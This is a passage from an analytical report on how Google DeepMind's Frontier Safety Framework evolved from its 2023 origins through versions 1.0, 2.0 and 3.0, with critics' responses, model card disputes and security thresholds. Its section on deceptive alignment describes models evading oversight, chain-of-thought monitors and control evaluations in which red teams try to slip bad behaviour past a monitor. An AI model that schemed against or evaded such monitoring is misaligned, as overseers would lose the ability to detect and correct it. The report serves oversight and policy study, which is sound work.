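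The best evidence that Google DeepMind was drafting a framework before February 2024 is its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023). Britain's technology secretary had asked leading AI companies to describe their safety policies before the summit at Bletchley Park. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (2023), the companies published their answers on 27 October, the day the government set out its own guidance on safety processes.

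Google DeepMind wrote in its answer that a "cross-functional team" was already exploring safety frameworks for frontier models. It sketched one possible procedure:

1. Before training, Google would put a model into a risk category by comparing its expected performance with that of models it had already assessed, leaving a margin for error.
2. During training, staff would check that the model was not doing much better than expected, and some categories would already need safeguards.
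3. After training, Google would apply the safeguards for that category. A team that wanted to relax them would have to go to an expert committee.

This sketch was in some ways stricter than the framework that followed. Under the October procedure, a new model would start with safeguards based on a forecast, and loosening them would require permission. Version 1.0 called for extra safeguards only after a test gave a warning. The sketch also recommended safeguards for each risk category, which version 1.0 left for later. Google DeepMind described the procedure as one option it was exploring, and it may have had good reasons to drop the idea. For example, forecasts made before training might be wrong too often to be useful.

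This evidence suggests that the AI Safety and Alignment organization announced in February 2024 did not produce the framework. The cross-functional team was working at least 117 days before the announcement, and Google published version 1.0 only 86 days after it. Albergotti (2024) also reported in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* that the company had worked on early warning systems for more than a year.

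Still, the new organization could have shaped the framework. Dragan and colleagues wrote that the Frontier Safety Team "coordinated the cross-functional effort" behind it. The similar wording suggests this effort continued the work of October 2023, but doesn't prove that the same people were involved. The team had also built a set of tests and tried them on Google's best models, which gave the framework existing work to draw on.

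Between October and May, the drafters also replaced the risk categories with CCLs and dropped persuasion, one of October's four priorities for new tests. Dragan might have influenced any of these decisions, but so might Dafoe, King or Demis Hassabis, all of whom Google also credited with leading the work.

Outside influences are at least as plausible an explanation for the framework as internal ones. Google cited the British guidance, a METR post on responsible scaling, and the safety policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, and it thanked METR for its help. Two of Google's main competitors had already published frameworks before Google published its own in May 2024.

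### The Seoul commitments

Google published version 1.0 just before governments and AI companies met in Seoul for the follow-up to the Bletchley summit. On 20 May, *Looking ahead to the AI Seoul Summit* (Lue, 2024) presented the framework as a contribution to the summit's discussions of shared rules for managing risk. The next day, Google and fifteen other companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

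The companies promised to publish frameworks on how they would measure the risks of their frontier models. According to the UK government's press release, each framework would set out when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless reduced, and how the company would keep risks below that threshold. If it could not, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies would take advice on the thresholds from trusted parties, including their home governments as appropriate, and publish the thresholds before a summit in France in early 2025.

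According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, the companies also promised to set up internal accountability and governance with enough resources, and to be open about how they were carrying out the commitments.

None of this was legally binding, but Google had now promised more than the framework it had published four days earlier provided. The framework's CCLs marked a "heightened" risk without establishing what would be intolerable. Its fallback allowed extra testing instead of a halt. It named no governance body, and Google was only considering whether to alert outsiders when a model triggered a warning. To meet its commitments, Google would have to revise the framework by early 2025.

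Version 1.0 could not have been a response to the signed commitments, but officials had asked Irving to check the wording of the commitments weeks earlier, and Google probably saw a draft before 17 May. The summit helps explain why Google published when it did, but most of the content came from work done in 2023.

### Criticism and a reply

The day after publication, the AI safety commentator Zach Stein-Perlman posted the most detailed early criticism, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* (2024). His main complaint was that the document "uses the word 'aim' a lot and the word 'commit' never." Google could miss every scheduled test without breaking a promise. He added that the text was too vague to commit to anyway, because Google had not tied its mitigations to test results or any other trigger.

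Mowshowitz agreed with the overall verdict, though he welcomed having any framework at all. For each CCL he asked what Google would do if a model reached it, and concluded that he did not know: "We have mitigation levels, but we have no mitigation plans." He suggested his own plans, which rose from security level 2 or 3 with level 1 deployment safeguards to level 4 security with no release. He proposed deleting the weights only for the most dangerous models, and not if the developer had built one on purpose and knew exactly what it was doing. His criticism was fair, since Google had set thresholds without settling how it would respond to them.

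Both critics thought the thresholds were high. Mowshowitz called Autonomy level 1 "a five alarm fire" and machine learning R&D level 2 "the singularity", the point at which AI progress runs away from human control. Stein-Perlman argued more cautiously that nobody could call a threshold too high without knowing what safeguards would apply below it, which was another reason to want the missing plans.

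Mowshowitz also found it strange that Google had left persuasion out of the framework after testing Gemini 1.5 for it. A commenter on his post replied that persuasion was much less likely to cause extreme harm than the abilities Google had included.

Rohin Shah, who had helped develop the framework, replied in the LessWrong discussion of Stein-Perlman's post. He explained the lack of commitments by saying that Google DeepMind preferred to "try it out for a while and iron out any issues", because the science was young. He pointed out that the company was already testing for dangerous capabilities without having committed to it, and had published results for Gemini 1.5. He also said he was glad that Google's leaders took commitments seriously enough to think about which ones they would make.

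This is a decent reason not to commit to a fixed test schedule in May 2024, but a weaker one for leaving out the link between thresholds and safeguards, because Google could have published recommendations labeled as provisional.

Shah's other answers clarified parts of the framework. Stein-Perlman had complained that it did not require tests after release, when users find new ways to get more out of a model. Shah apologized for the poor wording and said the three-month rule also applied after release. Stein-Perlman was also disappointed that Google put its current security at level 0, and that every level except the top one let some staff access the weights alone. Shah replied that Google already had an insider threat program and advanced red-teaming, both of which RAND lists at its level 3. If so, "level 0" understated Google's security, although Shah noted that he did not know the details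 himself.

Stein-Perlman had found it unclear whether "deployment" included Google's internal use of a model, and Shah confirmed that it normally meant outside release. Stein-Perlman replied that he was more worried about a model scheming and escaping while Google used it to develop AI, which the planned monitoring for internal misuse did not seem to address. Shah agreed that the deployment mitigations were "targeted at misuse only". He said that he and his colleagues had started with misuse because they expected it to appear first, and that they would need to do more work on misaligned AI.

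## June 2024 to February 2025: product teams join, and version 2.0

Google published version 2.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework on 4 February 2025, less than nine months after the first. By then Google DeepMind had taken over the Gemini chatbot app and the tools that outside programmers use to build on Gemini, so a division that had mostly done research and trained models now also ran products for the public. On the day version 2.0 came out, Google also dropped its old promises not to make AI for weapons or surveillance.

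### What the AGI safety team planned

In August 2024, two months before the first product team moved, Shah and colleagues described the AGI safety team's recent work. When a reader asked about the team's size, they replied that any number from 30 to 50 people was defensible, depending on where one drew the boundary. That range excluded people working on the safety of current products or on resistance to deliberate attacks.

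Two of the team's plans appeared in version 2.0. Shah and colleagues wanted to decide which safeguards each Critical Capability Level (CCL) required, which they described as "high on our list of priorities". They were also studying how misaligned models might cause harm, having previously concentrated on misuse.

They responded to the complaint that version 1.0 contained no commitments by writing that they cared more about "whether the work is actually done". They believed their tests of Gemini 1.5 had ruled out extreme risk with high confidence. This is a reasonable answer as long as Google keeps publishing its results, since outsiders can't otherwise know whether it did the work.

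Another reader thought the team should spend most of its time on practical tests and defenses for current models. The reply was that doing only this would slow the team's research roughly tenfold, because most everyday safety work has little to do with misalignment. The team has since moved some way towards the reader's position. In *A Summary of Recent Work* (2026), Shah and Farquhar explain that they used to avoid Gemini's immediate priorities and now work closely with the Gemini teams. They give the technical reason that today's models probably resemble the ones that will speed up AI research, and do not mention any reorganization.

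### The app and the developer tools

On 17 October 2024 Sundar Pichai told employees that the Gemini app team would join Google DeepMind. The team had belonged to Knowledge & Information, the division that also ran Search, advertising, Maps and shopping, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces big reorg* (2024). Its head, Sissie Hsiao, would report to Demis Hassabis, according to Mobile World Live's *Google moves Gemini AI team to DeepMind*. Google moved the teams working on its older Assistant for phones and home devices to the hardware division.

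Pichai's reasons all concerned product development, and he did not mention safety. Pichai (2024) said in *The AI opportunity* that bringing the teams together would improve feedback, get new models into the app quickly, and make post-training more efficient. Post-training is the work done on a model after its main training run, and it largely determines how the model answers people.

On 9 January 2025, Logan Kilpatrick, who led the developer product, announced that Google AI Studio, a website for trying out Gemini, and the Gemini Developer API, through which other companies' software calls the model, were also moving to Google DeepMind with their teams. He wanted to "accelerate the research to developer pipeline", according to Neowin's *More teams are merging into Google DeepMind*. According to a summary of a talk he gave later that year, published by AI Engineer (2025), Google DeepMind as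 a result did the research, made the models, and delivered them to consumers through the app and to developers through the API.

Both moves changed the organization around the safety groups, but not the groups' place in it or whom they reported to. Google has to install most of its safeguards against misuse, such as filters and account monitoring, in the app and the API. Before October, a tester in Google DeepMind who wanted a new filter in the app needed the cooperation of another division. Afterwards the testers and the app team both answered to Hassabis, which should have made safeguards quicker to install. The change also gave Hassabis a larger stake in launching on time, since a delay would now hurt a product he was responsible for.

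### The thresholds

Version 2.0, like version 1.0, has seven CCLs, five about misuse and two about a model that works against human control. The security levels in the table come from RAND's scale of 1 to 5, where each level is meant to withstand a more capable attacker than the one below.

| CCL in version 2.0 | Change from version 1.0 | Security level | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift 1: significantly help an actor with few resources cause a mass-casualty event | Adds chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and drops the separate CCL for helping experts create new biological threats | 2 | Tighter on types of weapon, looser on experts |
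| Cyber autonomy 1: drastically cut the cost of complete attacks on poorly defended organizations | Full automation becomes one example, where it used to be the test | 2 | Tighter |
| Cyber uplift 1: cut the cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold, compared with 2024 tools | Covers help to skilled attackers as well as amateurs | 2 | Mostly clarifies |
| Machine learning R&D uplift 1: speed up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | The example used to be a tripling of progress in algorithms | 3 | Unclear, since the two examples measure different things |
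| Machine learning R&D autonomy 1: fully automate AI research at a competitive cost | The cost used to be "a fraction" of human labor | 4 | Tighter |
| Instrumental reasoning 1: understand its situation and evade basic oversight well enough that a serious loss of control is possible | New | None set | Tighter |
| Instrumental reasoning 2: do the same even while someone monitors its outputs | New | None set | Tighter |

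Google removed the Autonomy domain, which had covered a model that earns money and runs copies of itself on rented computers. Google explained in a footnote that the new section on misalignment covered most of the advanced risk. It had also concluded that the risk of misuse of such a model would require only level 2 security and no extra safeguards on use.

The replacement is only partial, because the instrumental reasoning CCLs measure stealth and awareness, and a model that copies itself openly at a criminal's request needs neither. Google may have good evidence that this danger is minor, but it did not publish its analysis, so this change loosens the framework.

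### Security for the weights

In version 1.0, Google set out its own five-step security scale but did not say which step a dangerous model required. In version 2.0, it replaced that scale with RAND's and recommended a level for each misuse CCL. This made the framework stricter, although Google adopted RAND's principles without the concrete measures RAND lists, which would have been easier to check.

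The recommended security levels are modest for most of the dangers. Three of the five misuse CCLs now get RAND level 2, whereas the first step above ordinary practice on Google's old scale was roughly equal to level 3. Rohin Shah had written in 2024 that Google already had some protections that RAND lists at level 3. If so, a model that could help a small group cause mass casualties might need little or no new protection for its weights. Google noted that its actual security might often exceed the recommendations.

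Google's argument for level 2 in the CBRN case is that actors with few resources are unlikely to be able to steal a model. However, a capable group could steal the weights and publish them for anyone to use, and Google admitted that a leak could be "highly damaging". For cyber attacks, its argument relied on defenses improving as models did, as it still does in version 3.1.

Google reserved its strictest recommendations for models that can do AI research, because a thief could use such a model to build a stronger one. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) added that the spread of these models could make it much harder for society to manage the pace of AI development.

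Google allowed itself exceptions. One covered openly released weights, and version 3.1 keeps it. Google might also lower a level if the model was not meaningfully more capable than models that were already widely available and had caused no demonstrable harm.

### Safeguards before release

Google replaced its four-step scale for deployment mitigations with one procedure for every model that reaches a misuse CCL. The procedure requires safeguards, a safety case, approval before release and review afterwards, much as in version 3.1. It came from level 2 of the old scale. Some CCLs might have needed only level 1 under version 1.0, so applying the procedure to all of them tightened the rules.

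Version 2.0 dropped some of the earlier detail, though. Level 2 had required a red team to show before release that the safeguards met a preset target. Version 2.0 calls for "assurance evaluations" without specifying a target. It also omits the earlier measures against misuse inside the company.

The approval rule is also narrow because it applies only to "general availability", which Google defined as public release for production use without significant restrictions. A limited trial could therefore go ahead before any governance body had approved the safety case. This is sensible for a few trusted testers, but Google did not say how large a trial could be before the rule applied.

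### Testing and stopping

In version 2.0, Google dropped the sixfold and three-month rules from its testing schedule. It now intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any model that might show an exceptional jump in ability. The new schedule is looser because an outsider could have noticed a missed test under the old one, even though it was only an aim.

The change also weakens the alert threshold. The right distance below the CCL depends on when the next tests will be, and version 2.0 sets no date for them. Google said it might test more often or move the threshold if progress made the safety margin too small.

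Tom Lue, Google DeepMind's general counsel and head of governance, gave a partial reason on the day of release. He told Semafor that new models were gaining ability at "test time", when people use them, and that AI agents would soon use more tools and take on more tasks. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) gave the example of R1, a powerful model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that owed much of its ability to computation at test time. Google's definition of effective compute does not count this computation, so the sixfold rule was already out of date.

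The three-month rule didn't have this problem because it didn't depend on effective compute. Google's announcement did not list the schedule among the key updates. A vague schedule would be convenient for an organization that wants to launch faster, and Pichai had given speed as a reason for moving the app team. But Lue didn't connect the schedule to speed, and his explanation accounts for at least half of the change.

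Google also weakened its language on pausing training. Under version 1.0, Google "would" pause or add further protocols if its safeguards were not ready in time. Under version 2.0, the response plan "may involve" a pause. The approval rule for general release, however, is firmer than anything in version 1.0.

### Models that deceive

The most original part of version 2.0 deals with deceptive alignment, which Google defined as the risk that AI systems "purposefully undermine human control". Google did not say how likely this was.

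Google's method starts from a model's chain of thought, the text that many recent models write while working through a problem. If tests show that Heron, the invented model from the start of this report, cannot understand its situation or evade basic oversight well enough to cause serious trouble, staff write a safety case based on its inability. If Heron can do these things, it has reached instrumental reasoning level 1, and staff need a different argument. They set up an automated monitor to read Heron's reasoning in high-stakes uses. They then run a control evaluation, in which a red team assumes Heron is hostile and tries to get bad behavior past the monitor. If the monitor reliably catches the bad behavior, that result becomes the new safety case. Once the monitor can no longer pass the test, Heron has reached level 2.

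Google proposed no safeguard for level 2, only "future work". It did not say that it would stop training or withdraw a model that reached that level, which is the obvious response if nobody can tell whether the model is deceiving them.

The monitoring depends on models writing down their actual reasoning. Shah and Farquhar recalled that when they took up this work, most people they heard from thought the chain of thought was too unreliable to be useful. They disagreed because the unreliable cases tended to involve easy tasks, where a model could reach the answer without writing anything. On a hard task, such as planning sabotage that nobody will notice, a model needs the written steps to succeed, so a monitor has something to read. They later reported experiments that supported this. They acknowledged that the argument shows only that the information must be in the chain of thought, and that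 people might not always understand it.

Helen King, then a senior director leading responsibility work, had a similar hope in February 2025. She compared the new reasoning models to a school exam "when you have to explain your thinking". Semafor's reporter was less concerned and wrote that deceptive models were "nothing to lose sleep over".

Version 1.0 had only listed misaligned AI as a possible later addition, so version 2.0's section on it tightens the framework. However, Google phrased the section mainly as advice on what developers "should" do. Shah and Farquhar claim that Google was the first company to include a section on misalignment in such a framework. They distinguish this from rules on autonomy or automated AI research, which other companies already had.

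### Who decides, and who hears about it

Version 2.0 names three bodies that could approve a response plan, where version 1.0 named none: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how Google was carrying out the framework. This is stricter, but Google introduced the list with "such as" and joined the last two items with "and/or", so it can choose which body decides. Going by their names, only the Trust & Compliance Council sits outside Google DeepMind, which by then ran the Gemini app, and Google did not have to use that council.

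In May 2024 Google was only "exploring" when to alert outsiders. It now aimed to share information with governments, possibly including test results and plans for safeguards, if a model reached a CCL and posed "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". A model that reached a CCL with safeguards Google considered adequate would not meet this condition. Google also made outside testing optional.

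### Waiting for other companies

Near the start of version 2.0, Google wrote that its own adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". This condition, which version 1.0 did not have, is the most significant loosening in the document because it applies to the whole framework.

Google called security a collective-action problem. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models, and each model has a 20% chance of having its weights stolen. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one model is stolen is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If Google alone spends heavily and cuts its own risk to 5%, it bears the full cost of the improvement, but the overall chance falls only to about 61%. If all five companies do the same, it falls to about 23%.

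The argument depends on the models being equal. If Google alone has the dangerous model, cutting its risk from 20% to 5% cuts the world's risk by the same amount. So the condition is least justified when Google is ahead of its competitors, which is also when Google may be most tempted to use it.

It also fits some protocols better than others. Strong isolation of weights is expensive and slows research, and Google insisted that the whole field adopt level 4 together for the most dangerous research models. A company can test its own model before release for much less, and the results are useful whatever other companies do. Google could have limited the condition to the top security levels.

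Google did not say how many companies would have to act, or how similar their protocols would have to be. METR's December 2025 list of twelve companies included OpenAI and Anthropic but not DeepSeek. Depending on the reading, Google's condition had either been largely met or would remain unmet until every serious competitor acted.

### Who wrote version 2.0

Lewis Ho, Celine Smith, Claudia van der Salm, Joslyn Barnhart and Rohin Shah developed the new version. All of them had also developed the first version except Barnhart, who had contributed to it. Allan Dafoe, Anca Dragan, Hassabis, King and Lue were again among the leaders. The credits do not include Hsiao or Kilpatrick.

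Given this continuity, the arrival of the product teams probably doesn't explain the framework's new content. The AI Studio team arrived 26 days before publication, which was probably too late to matter. The Gemini app team arrived 110 days before, and its managers might have commented on drafts, but the two biggest additions were already on the safety team's list in August. Outside groups may have contributed more. Google thanked the UK AI Safety Institute, METR and Redwood Research, among others, and Redwood had helped develop the idea of control evaluations.

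Shah and Farquhar wrote in 2026 that version 2.0 "substantially strengthened" the framework. They are right about the safeguards and the section on misalignment, but they did not mention the vaguer test schedule or the condition about other companies.

### Weapons and surveillance

Google announced version 2.0 on its main blog in a post that also replaced its AI Principles, the ethical rules it had published in 2018. Hassabis and James Manyika, Google's senior vice-president for technology and society, wrote the post, according to Fortune's *Google's AI views evolve in an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape* (2025).

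The old principles came out of a dispute over Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense. After an outcry, Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop weapons or certain kinds of surveillance, according to *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) by EPIC, an American privacy group.

Tiku and De Vynck (2025) reported in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* that the principles still had a section headed "Applications we will not pursue" on 30 January 2025. The section listed weapons, surveillance, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and uses that broke international law and human rights principles. The ban on weapons covered technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google ditches promise not to develop AI weapons*.

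Hassabis and Manyika replaced the list with a promise to assess whether each project's benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks". They also promised to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, which kept a softer form of one of the four bans. EPIC thought the new language was vague enough to let Google work on military weapons and surveillance.

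Google's post, *Responsible AI*, described a global competition for leadership in AI. It argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that "supports national security". It added that billions of people now used AI as a general technology, and that many governments and international bodies had since published their own principles. When Bloomberg asked for comment, a spokesperson responded by sending the post (Love, Solon and Alba, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, 2025). An AFP report in Fortune, *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), noted that the change came weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration.

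The announcements about the framework and the AI Principles appeared in the same post, and the credits of version 2.0 include both Hassabis and Manyika. Google presented the two documents together as preparation for the next stage of AI, but didn't say that either had affected the other. The framework's stated purpose does include enabling AI deployment "consistent with our AI Principles". Google corrected the framework's link to the principles in March 2025.

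The change still affects what Google's published rules cover. The framework covers criminals and other hostile actors who misuse a model, and models that escape control. It doesn't cover a customer such as a defense ministry that uses Gemini with Google's agreement. The old principles ruled out some such uses. After 4 February, neither the principles nor the framework contained a flat ban on building weapons.

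### The Paris summit

Google released version 2.0 a week before an international AI summit in Paris. It had promised at Seoul to publish its risk thresholds by the Paris summit, which is the best explanation for the release date. In its announcement, Google DeepMind referred to the Seoul commitments and said it hoped the new version would contribute to further progress.

Google met the deadline but did not do everything it had promised. It met its commitment on internal accountability by naming bodies to approve its response plans. It still had not defined when a risk would be intolerable, since the CCLs marked only "heightened risk of severe harm". At Seoul it had also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risk it could not keep below the threshold, but now it wrote only that it might pause. It added that its adoption of the protocols might depend on other companies, although OpenAI,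 Anthropic and several other main competitors had signed the same commitments.

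## February to September 2025: disputed safety reports, and version 3.0

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, seven weeks after publishing version 2.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework. It published no safety results with the model, and British parliamentarians were still complaining about this at the end of August. Google issued version 3.0 of the framework on 22 September.

### The missing model card

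Developers usually publish a model card with a new model, describing what it can do, where it fails and how they tested it. Google said 2.5 Pro led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but released it without a card. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) listed three earlier promises that Google seemed to have broken. At the White House in July 2023, Google had agreed to publish a report, including safety tests, on every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. That October it accepted a G7 code of conduct that also called for public reporting, and in May 2024 it signed the Seoul commitments.

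On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no card because the release was "experimental". She said Google wanted a limited release so it could collect feedback and improve the model, and would publish a card at the production launch. But days earlier, as TIME pointed out, Google had given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

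Google then published its safety information in pieces. The campaign group PauseAI set out most of the dates in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*.

| Date in 2025 | What Google published | Information on severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Gemini 2.5 Pro, as an "experimental" release | None |
| 16 April | First model card, eight pages | One line listing framework tests, with no results |
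| 28 April | Updated card, 17 pages | Test results, and a mention of unnamed outside testers |
| 9 May | Second update | Repeat cyber tests on a newer version of the model |
| Late June | A longer technical report | Still no names of outside testers |
| 1 August | Card for a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Full framework results, at launch |

Google published its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after the model came out. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gave scores for tone and for following instructions, and listed a report on dangerous capabilities as "coming soon". Google published the model's results on the framework's dangerous-capability tests 12 days after the card.

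Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that nobody would accept a car or a plane whose maker planned to look into safety later. The comparison is a little unfair if Google had tested the model and only failed to publish the results. But outsiders could not know in April whether Google had tested it, and safety reports exist so that they don't have to take the company's word.

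### The parliamentarians' letter

On 29 August PauseAI's British branch published an open letter signed by 60 parliamentarians, some of them from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a digital rights campaigner. The web page for PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63. The letter accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" and asked it to count any publicly accessible model as deployed, set a timetable for safety reports, and name the government agencies and outside groups that test each model, with dates.

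Google replied that it was honoring its commitments. It told Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute. Google also named three private testers to TIME (Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis) and said it had shared the model with the institute only after the release on 25 March.

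That last detail is more damaging to Google than most of the letter. A year earlier, Politico had reported that Google DeepMind was the only major lab to let the institute test models before release, but government testers started on 2.5 Pro only after the public had access to it.

Whether Google broke its Seoul commitments depends on the commitment. The companies promised to assess risks before deploying a model and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves Google room to rely on its own staff. PauseAI itself claimed only that Google had violated the spirit of this commitment. The companies also promised to explain how outsiders, including governments, were involved in the assessment. In April, Nolan and Kahn asked Google whether the British or American institute had tested the model, and Google did not answer. It answered TIME in August. The commitment set no deadline,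 but taking that long to answer a direct question is hard to reconcile with it.

The letter says the card came a month after the release, but the first version came after 22 days. It omits the results Google published on 28 April. Other companies were as slow or slower. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, and by late August xAI had published none for Grok 4, according to TIME. Joseph Miller, PauseAI's British director, said the group picked Google because it was nearby.

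None of this broke version 2.0 of the framework, which did not commit Google to publishing any results. But the framework's rule on approving safety cases applied only to general availability. If 2.5 Pro had reached a CCL, Google could have kept the "experimental" label, offered the model to hundreds of millions of people, and argued that it did not yet need an approved safety case.

### Two alert thresholds

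Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reach a CCL, but it passed the alert threshold for Cyber uplift level 1, the ability to cut the cost of major attacks at least tenfold. Google's older test suite used "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated server and find hidden information. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 75 of 76 easy exercises, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card*, which Google updated on 9 May 2025, also gives results for a new benchmark that tests reconnaissance, building tools, using them, and staying hidden. On that benchmark, the model solved 6 of 8 easy challenges, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones.

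Google built the new benchmark because the old suite could rule out a fully automated attack, but not a model that helps a human attacker work faster at a stage the suite didn't cover. Google concluded that a revised model might reach the CCL within a few months, and planned to test more often and speed up work on its safeguards. In May it repeated some of the cyber tests on a newer version, which did slightly better on the medium challenges and no better on the hard ones.

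It isn't clear whether Google's staff knew about the alert when they released the model. In the April card, Google listed framework evaluations among the activities "held prior to release". The May card drops that phrase and mentions the framework tests in a separate sentence. The spokesperson who described the pre-release testing on 2 April named two kinds of evaluation, neither of them the framework's. All this may be careless wording, but Google also wrote in May that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a CCL, and a company would use that argument if it had launched before finishing the new tests.

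The argument depends on the buffer between each alert threshold and its CCL, which is meant to keep a model from reaching the CCL before Google's next regular round of tests. In the spring, 2.5 Pro stayed under the alert threshold for CBRN weapons. About four months after 2.5 Pro's release, Google could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the CBRN CCL itself.

Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 that follows several lines of reasoning in parallel. Google tested it in full under version 2.0's rule on exceptional jumps in ability. Staff might have missed the jump if they had relied on the buffer alone. Eight company experts and seven outside experts worked through what an attacker with few resources would need, and judged that the model gave substantially more help than web searches with some steps. Google concluded in its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) that the model had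 reached the CBRN alert threshold, and that deciding whether it had reached the CCL would take more study.

Google then treated the model as if it might be dangerous. It added measures to stop harmful answers and limited how fast people could use the model. An automated system flagged suspicious use for human reviewers, some of them weapons specialists, and Google could disable accounts. Staff wrote a safety case, which the Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed before launch. Google did not have to strengthen security for the weights, because it already met RAND level 2, the level version 2.0 recommended for this CCL.

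This was more than version 2.0 required, since Google had not established that the model was at the CCL. The outside testing was less complete. Google reported only "interim results" from independent testers it did not name, and their work on deceptive behavior was still going on when the card came out. The AI Agent Index, an academic catalog of AI agents, found that Google also mentioned outside testers for the Gemini app without identifying them.

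### Kavukcuoglu's new post

On 11 June 2025 Sundar Pichai made Koray Kavukcuoglu Google's chief AI architect, a new senior vice-president post. Kavukcuoglu had joined DeepMind in 2012 and was its chief technology officer. Pichai wrote in a memo that Kavukcuoglu would bring Google's models into its products faster, with "faster iteration, and greater efficiency" (Albergotti, 2025, *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments*). Kavukcuoglu would also move from London to California. In April Google had given the Gemini app to Josh Woodward, who had run Google Labs, its unit for experimental products.

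As chief AI architect, Kavukcuoglu now reported to Pichai, and as chief technology officer he reported to Demis Hassabis, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). This report does not count his appointment as a leadership change, because Hassabis still headed Google DeepMind and the safety groups stayed where they were. But it gave the person in charge of building the models a direct line to Google's chief executive and a brief to ship faster. The appointment mattered more when Kavukcuoglu took over the daily running of Google DeepMind in August 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported.

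DeepMind's safety leadership appears to have been stable. According to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*, three people signed the announcement of version 3.0: John "Four" Flynn, who was in charge of security and privacy; Helen King, responsibility; and Anca Dragan, AI safety and alignment. There seems to be no public record of any of them starting or leaving those jobs between February and September 2025.

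### The thresholds in version 3.0

Version 3.0 still has seven CCLs and the same recommended security levels, but almost all the definitions changed. Google listed the dates of the earlier versions at the end of the document but not the differences, so readers have to compare the texts.

| Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift 1: significantly help an actor with few resources cause a mass-casualty event | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale | Covers more actors, but vaguer about the harm |
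| Cyber autonomy 1: drastically cut the cost of complete attacks on poorly defended organizations | Removed | Looser, unless the other cyber CCL covers such attacks |
| Cyber uplift 1: cut the cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold, compared with 2024 tools | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale, compared with no generative AI | Stricter comparison, but no number |
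| No equivalent | Harmful manipulation 1 (exploratory) | Tighter |
| Machine learning R&D uplift 1: can speed up AI progress substantially, or has done so, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Acceleration 1: has sped up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | Looser |
| Machine learning R&D autonomy 1: fully automate AI research at a competitive cost | Automation 1: fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Tighter if automating one team is enough |
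| Instrumental reasoning 1 and 2 | Same definitions, now "illustrative" | Looser |

In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Flynn, King and Dragan wrote that they had "sharpened" the definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest handling. The new definitions refer directly to harm, which is what Google cares about, instead of proxies such as cost. But they are less precise in one way, because they omit both of the numbers in version 2.0's thresholds.

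The change of comparison in the cyber CCL may matter a good deal. Suppose an attack costs $1 million without generative AI, $400,000 with the tools of 2024, and $60,000 with Heron, the invented model from earlier in this report. Under version 2.0, Heron cuts the cost by a factor of about 7, which is short of ten. Version 3.0 compares Heron with no generative AI, which makes the factor about 17, so Google can no longer treat the help from earlier chatbots as part of the baseline. But a factor of 17 doesn't settle whether Heron reaches the CCL, because somebody still has to judge whether Heron adds "expected harm at severe scale".

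That phrase can be read in two ways. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If Heron raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, it adds ten expected deaths a year. Heron crosses the threshold if only the attack itself has to be severe, but it might not if the expected total has to be severe. Google did not say which it meant.

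In version 2.0, a model crossed the acceleration threshold if it "can or has been used" to speed up AI development. In version 3.0, it crosses only if it "has been used" that way, so any advance warning has to come from the alert threshold below it. Google had a practical reason for the change. It admitted in the May model card that it had no dedicated tests for this CCL, and inferred that 2.5 Pro was below it from poor results on a set of research engineering tasks. In version 3.0, Google can use evidence about its own pace of research, because it argues that no other group is likely to try much harder than Google to use Google's models for AI research.

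### Testing, approval and acceptable risk

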